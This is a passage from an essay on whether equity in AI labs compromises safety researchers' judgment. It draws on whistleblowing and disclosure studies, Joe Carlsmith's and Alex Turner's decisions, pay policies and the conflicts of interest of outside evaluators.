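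Research on larger sums relies on company records. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 663 companies that had faced shareholder actions, and focused on the stock options they gave to ordinary employees. Companies that misreported their finances granted options equal to 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that didn't. Among the misreporting companies, those that avoided a whistleblower had granted 2.44% during the violation, and those that had one 1.37%. (The two comparisons cover slightly different periods.)

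Call and colleagues concluded that employees are less likely to report misconduct that benefits them, and that managers grant options partly to discourage reporting. Sloan disagreed in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, where he called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Another possible explanation is that fast-growing companies may grant more options and also have fewer unhappy employees. An experiment that assigned options at random could test this, but no company is likely to run one.

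Later work is consistent with this. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, companies did more to manage their reported earnings, through business decisions rather than accounting adjustments. The link was weaker where companies were monitored more closely, so strong outside oversight of a lab might reduce the effect of its employees' equity.

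Owning stock might instead make employees more willing to report fraud, because, as *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains, long-term shareholders benefit if someone stops a fraud before it gets out of hand. The same could be true of a safety researcher who thinks an accident would ruin Google. But the paper also cites research in which ordinary stock discouraged whistleblowing just as options did.

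This research applies most directly to a lab employee who discovers that the company has hidden a dangerous test result. It's less informative about a disagreement over whether a model is safe enough to release, where nobody has clearly done wrong and the researcher's job is to raise concerns. Options also create a sharper incentive than Google's stock units. If the share price falls from $110 to $100, an employee with an option to buy at $100 would gain nothing by exercising it, while a stock unit loses only 9% of its value.

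### Would disclosure help?

A researcher who can't hedge their shares can still disclose them, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with an adviser's help, and some advisers earned more when the guess was higher. Those advisers exaggerated the value, and did so much more when the guessers knew how the advisers were paid. The guessers became more sceptical, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than if they hadn't been told.

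In a dissertation of the same name, Cain suggests two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. They may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, and they may feel less guilty about it because "the audience has been warned".

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested whether advisers would behave better if they had a reputation to protect. Their 72 participants played repeated rounds in which clients chose between two jars and rated their advisers with stars. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them and 50 cents more if the client then picked a particular jar. Advisers showed no systematic bias when clients didn't know about the 50 cents, but they overvalued that jar when clients did know, and the clients didn't fully correct for it.

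Sah and Feiler (2020) list three studies, published between 2009 and 2019, in which disclosure improved the quality of advice, so whether disclosure does harm depends on the circumstances.

A Senate hearing differs greatly from the coin-jar experiment, because senators can question other witnesses and a safety researcher's professional reputation is worth far more than a star rating. The greater danger is that listeners would know about the researcher's Google shares but not how much to discount the testimony.

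In a later paper, Cain and colleagues still favoured transparency, provided nobody treated it as a substitute for removing the conflict of interest. Google's rules make that conflict hard to remove for unvested shares.

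## What have safety researchers done about their equity since?

Two years after Turner's dialogue, Joe Carlsmith faced a similar decision about shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, eventually leading a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.

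Carlsmith thinks the technology these companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. He might then have to argue for this even though it would probably destroy much of the value of his shares.

He raised the problem himself, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. This is sensible, but it only makes a loss easier to bear, since he would still lose the same amount of money.

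A commenter whom Carlsmith calls Adam asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Adam thought that, as a basic precaution, someone in such a job should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe. He had argued in an earlier post that AI companies should pay cash to the people who evaluate risks.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He thought that shares might bias people's judgment of the risks, and that even people who judged the risks correctly might choose what was best for their shares. He also pointed out that refusing equity wouldn't remove every financial pressure, since an employee may not want to put their salary at risk by annoying people.

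But he wouldn't turn the money down casually. He could donate it, and he guessed that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad, on balance, that some Anthropic staff had accepted their equity. He also gave personal reasons, including security, freedom to choose later jobs, help for his family and perhaps raising children.

His plan was to accept the equity, discuss it with colleagues, friends and advisers once he had started the work, and give it up later if his role or the wider situation changed. This resembles Turner's plan to hedge only if he became important, and it shares the weakness that the shares may have changed his judgment by then. Advice from friends outside the company should help a little.

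Anthropic's shares may also be harder to sell than Google's. They weren't listed on a stock exchange, and one employee in the same thread had not yet had a chance to sell any, so selling at vest wasn't an option for that person.

### Who should receive cash?

Carlsmith distinguished four policies that a lab, or the people around it, could adopt. He didn't endorse any of them.

Paying everyone in cash would remove this conflict for safety staff and for a lab's leaders, who hold the most equity and have the most influence. But it would be expensive. A commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. If half of that were equity, paying 1,000 such people entirely in cash would cost an extra $275 million a year. The lab would also lose one way of encouraging people to stay.

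A lab could instead pay only its safety staff in cash, at the same total value. With 50 people responsible for judging whether models are safe, the same arithmetic gives about $14 million a year. The lab would have to decide who counts as safety staff, and those people would miss out on any large rise in the share price. Adam proposed this, and Turner hoped Google might offer him something close to it.

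Labs could also pay safety staff substantially less than their colleagues by leaving out the equity without replacing it. Carlsmith thinks this would make safety jobs less attractive to people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. He thinks many strong AI researchers may be like that, and some of them would presumably work on making models more capable instead.

Finally, labs could keep paying everyone as they do now while others press safety researchers to refuse their shares. This would cost the company nothing, but researchers who refused would take a very large pay cut. The pressure would probably work best on those who care least about money, whose judgment the shares were least likely to distort.

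Paying safety staff the same amount in cash seems the easiest of these to defend, since it's cheap by a large lab's standards and requires no sacrifice from anyone. Its main limitation is that the leaders who can overrule the safety staff would still own shares.

### Pledges to charity

An Anthropic employee replied to Adam that equity didn't affect their decisions much. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, the most Anthropic would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. According to the thread, relatively early employees get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, and later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter.

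Unlike an excess pledge, this gives away a fixed fraction of the shares, whatever their price. It halves the employee's own potential loss, but the match can put far more money at stake for causes they care about. Suppose an early employee has $1 million of shares and pledges half. With the match, charities can expect $2 million. If the share price then halves, the employee loses $250,000 and the charities lose $1 million, assuming the match rises and falls with the share price.

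The employee accepted that this was a source of bias but didn't think their own shares added much to it. Many colleagues planned to give to similar causes, so the employee thought having no shares would leave 99% of their own altruistic reason for wanting Anthropic to succeed. If that's right, pledging or refusing equity would reduce only the selfish part of the conflict and couldn't make such a person neutral.

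The employee also couldn't remember ever thinking about their equity while arguing internally for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which fits the experiment in which negotiators' agents badly underestimated their own bias. The employee conceded the point but was confident that other pressures, such as their social circle and having a stable, high-status job, were much stronger. They thought even a decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily mattered ten times as much as the equity. One reader concluded from this that safety staff should both refuse the equity and plan how to deal with the social pressure.

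One commenter cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about the employee doing so, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a role where people needed to see that he was independent. Another countered that a warning might be more credible from a person who would lose money by giving it.

A further reply distinguished between audiences. Outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and many already believe that labs talk about extinction because it's good for business, so a researcher who speaks to them is better off without shares. A shared stake may help when speaking to colleagues. This distinction seems right, but it's awkward for a researcher who has to persuade both groups and can't hold shares only when speaking to colleagues.

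### Evaluators from outside

In 2023, Turner would have preferred to give the stop button to people outside Google. By late 2026, two leading labs had agreed to let outsiders in, but only to observe and report. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from the evaluation nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

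Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Adam wanted the same precaution for people inside the company, but Anthropic still pays its safety staff partly in shares.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. That rule matters more now that Anthropic staff are pledging equity to charity, because accepting such donations could make METR's budget depend on the share price of a company it evaluates. The former OpenAI employee at METR who sold their equity did so to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work.

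Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. It also turns down work if payment depends on the result, but it generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay market rates.

A US federal statute bars government employees from official work on matters that would affect their own investments, with exemptions for small holdings. It covers staff at the government's AI testing centre. Practice elsewhere seems to vary. When LessWrong users discussed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, one former employee wrote that several jobs in AI policy and safety evaluation required people to give up or donate their lab equity. Another commenter guessed that most jobs outside government didn't require this.

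A ban on shares doesn't remove an evaluator's other ties to a lab. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, and that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that wants to keep such a contract has a reason to please the lab.

Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. So Dagon's argument that colleagues influence people more than shares do may apply to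 outside evaluators too.

Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR can publish a warning, which might embarrass a company into stopping, but this is much weaker than the stop button Turner had in mind.

### Turner's resignation

The conflict that ended Turner's time at Google was about selling AI to the government, not about halting work on more capable AI. In January 2026, after US Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people, he began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, he also tried to stop Google from agreeing. He feared that the military would use Google's AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

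Turner recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care about losing a few stars. He focused on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition to Dean that about 250 people signed, and then met him for lunch. He also took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for limits on military contracts and a body to review them. Demis Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received their assessment.

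In late April, the press reported that Google had signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers this wording non-binding. Turner left on 9 June, according to his *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote about his resignation.

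Turner mentions equity only briefly in his account. Hassabis had told his biographer that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that he had chosen to build trust and have a seat at the table. Turner replied that a person at the table faces the same crisis with "worse incentives", such as equity, social bonds with colleagues and a self-image tied to the company. In 2023 he wasn't very worried that equity would change his own judgment, but he now seems to take the danger more seriously, at least for senior people.

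In a footnote, Turner explains why he put his hopes in Dean alone. He imagines several senior employees threatening to leave together, and Google offering some of them a $15 million retention bonus. Once a few had accepted, the others wouldn't know who was still committed, and they wouldn't quit either. Turner doesn't report that Google made anyone such an offer. The 2023 plans don't cover this case, because a hedge can cancel a researcher's exposure to shares they already expect to receive, but it can't protect them from new money the company offers during a dispute.

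Money can also make it easier to leave, though shares help only once they have vested. Turner thought Dean might be willing to leave partly because he was already rich and any technology company would want to hire him. Carlsmith hoped his equity would give him more freedom.

Turner did not say in either essay what he did with his Google stock, and he doesn't appear to have said so publicly elsewhere. If his first grant vested in equal monthly batches over four years from November 2023, he would normally have lost about 17 of the 48 batches by resigning.

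A commenter on the essay recalled offering in 2023 to "precommit to considering you a massive jerk" if Turner did anything selfish because of GOOG, and added that this had turned out to be unnecessary.

Turner's resignation is good evidence that equity doesn't always keep a safety researcher quiet or in the job. He opposed the deal inside Google for about two months, probably while shares were still vesting, and then left. But he is one person, and he might have resigned sooner without the shares. The dispute also put less of Google's value at risk than the stop button would, since a company of its size can refuse a Pentagon contract and continue its other business.

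The public examples are also skewed, because people who stay quiet to protect their shares are unlikely to publish an essay about it. More than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified AI contracts, but Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. Some of the others may have stayed because of their equity, salaries or colleagues, or because they believed they could do more good at Google.
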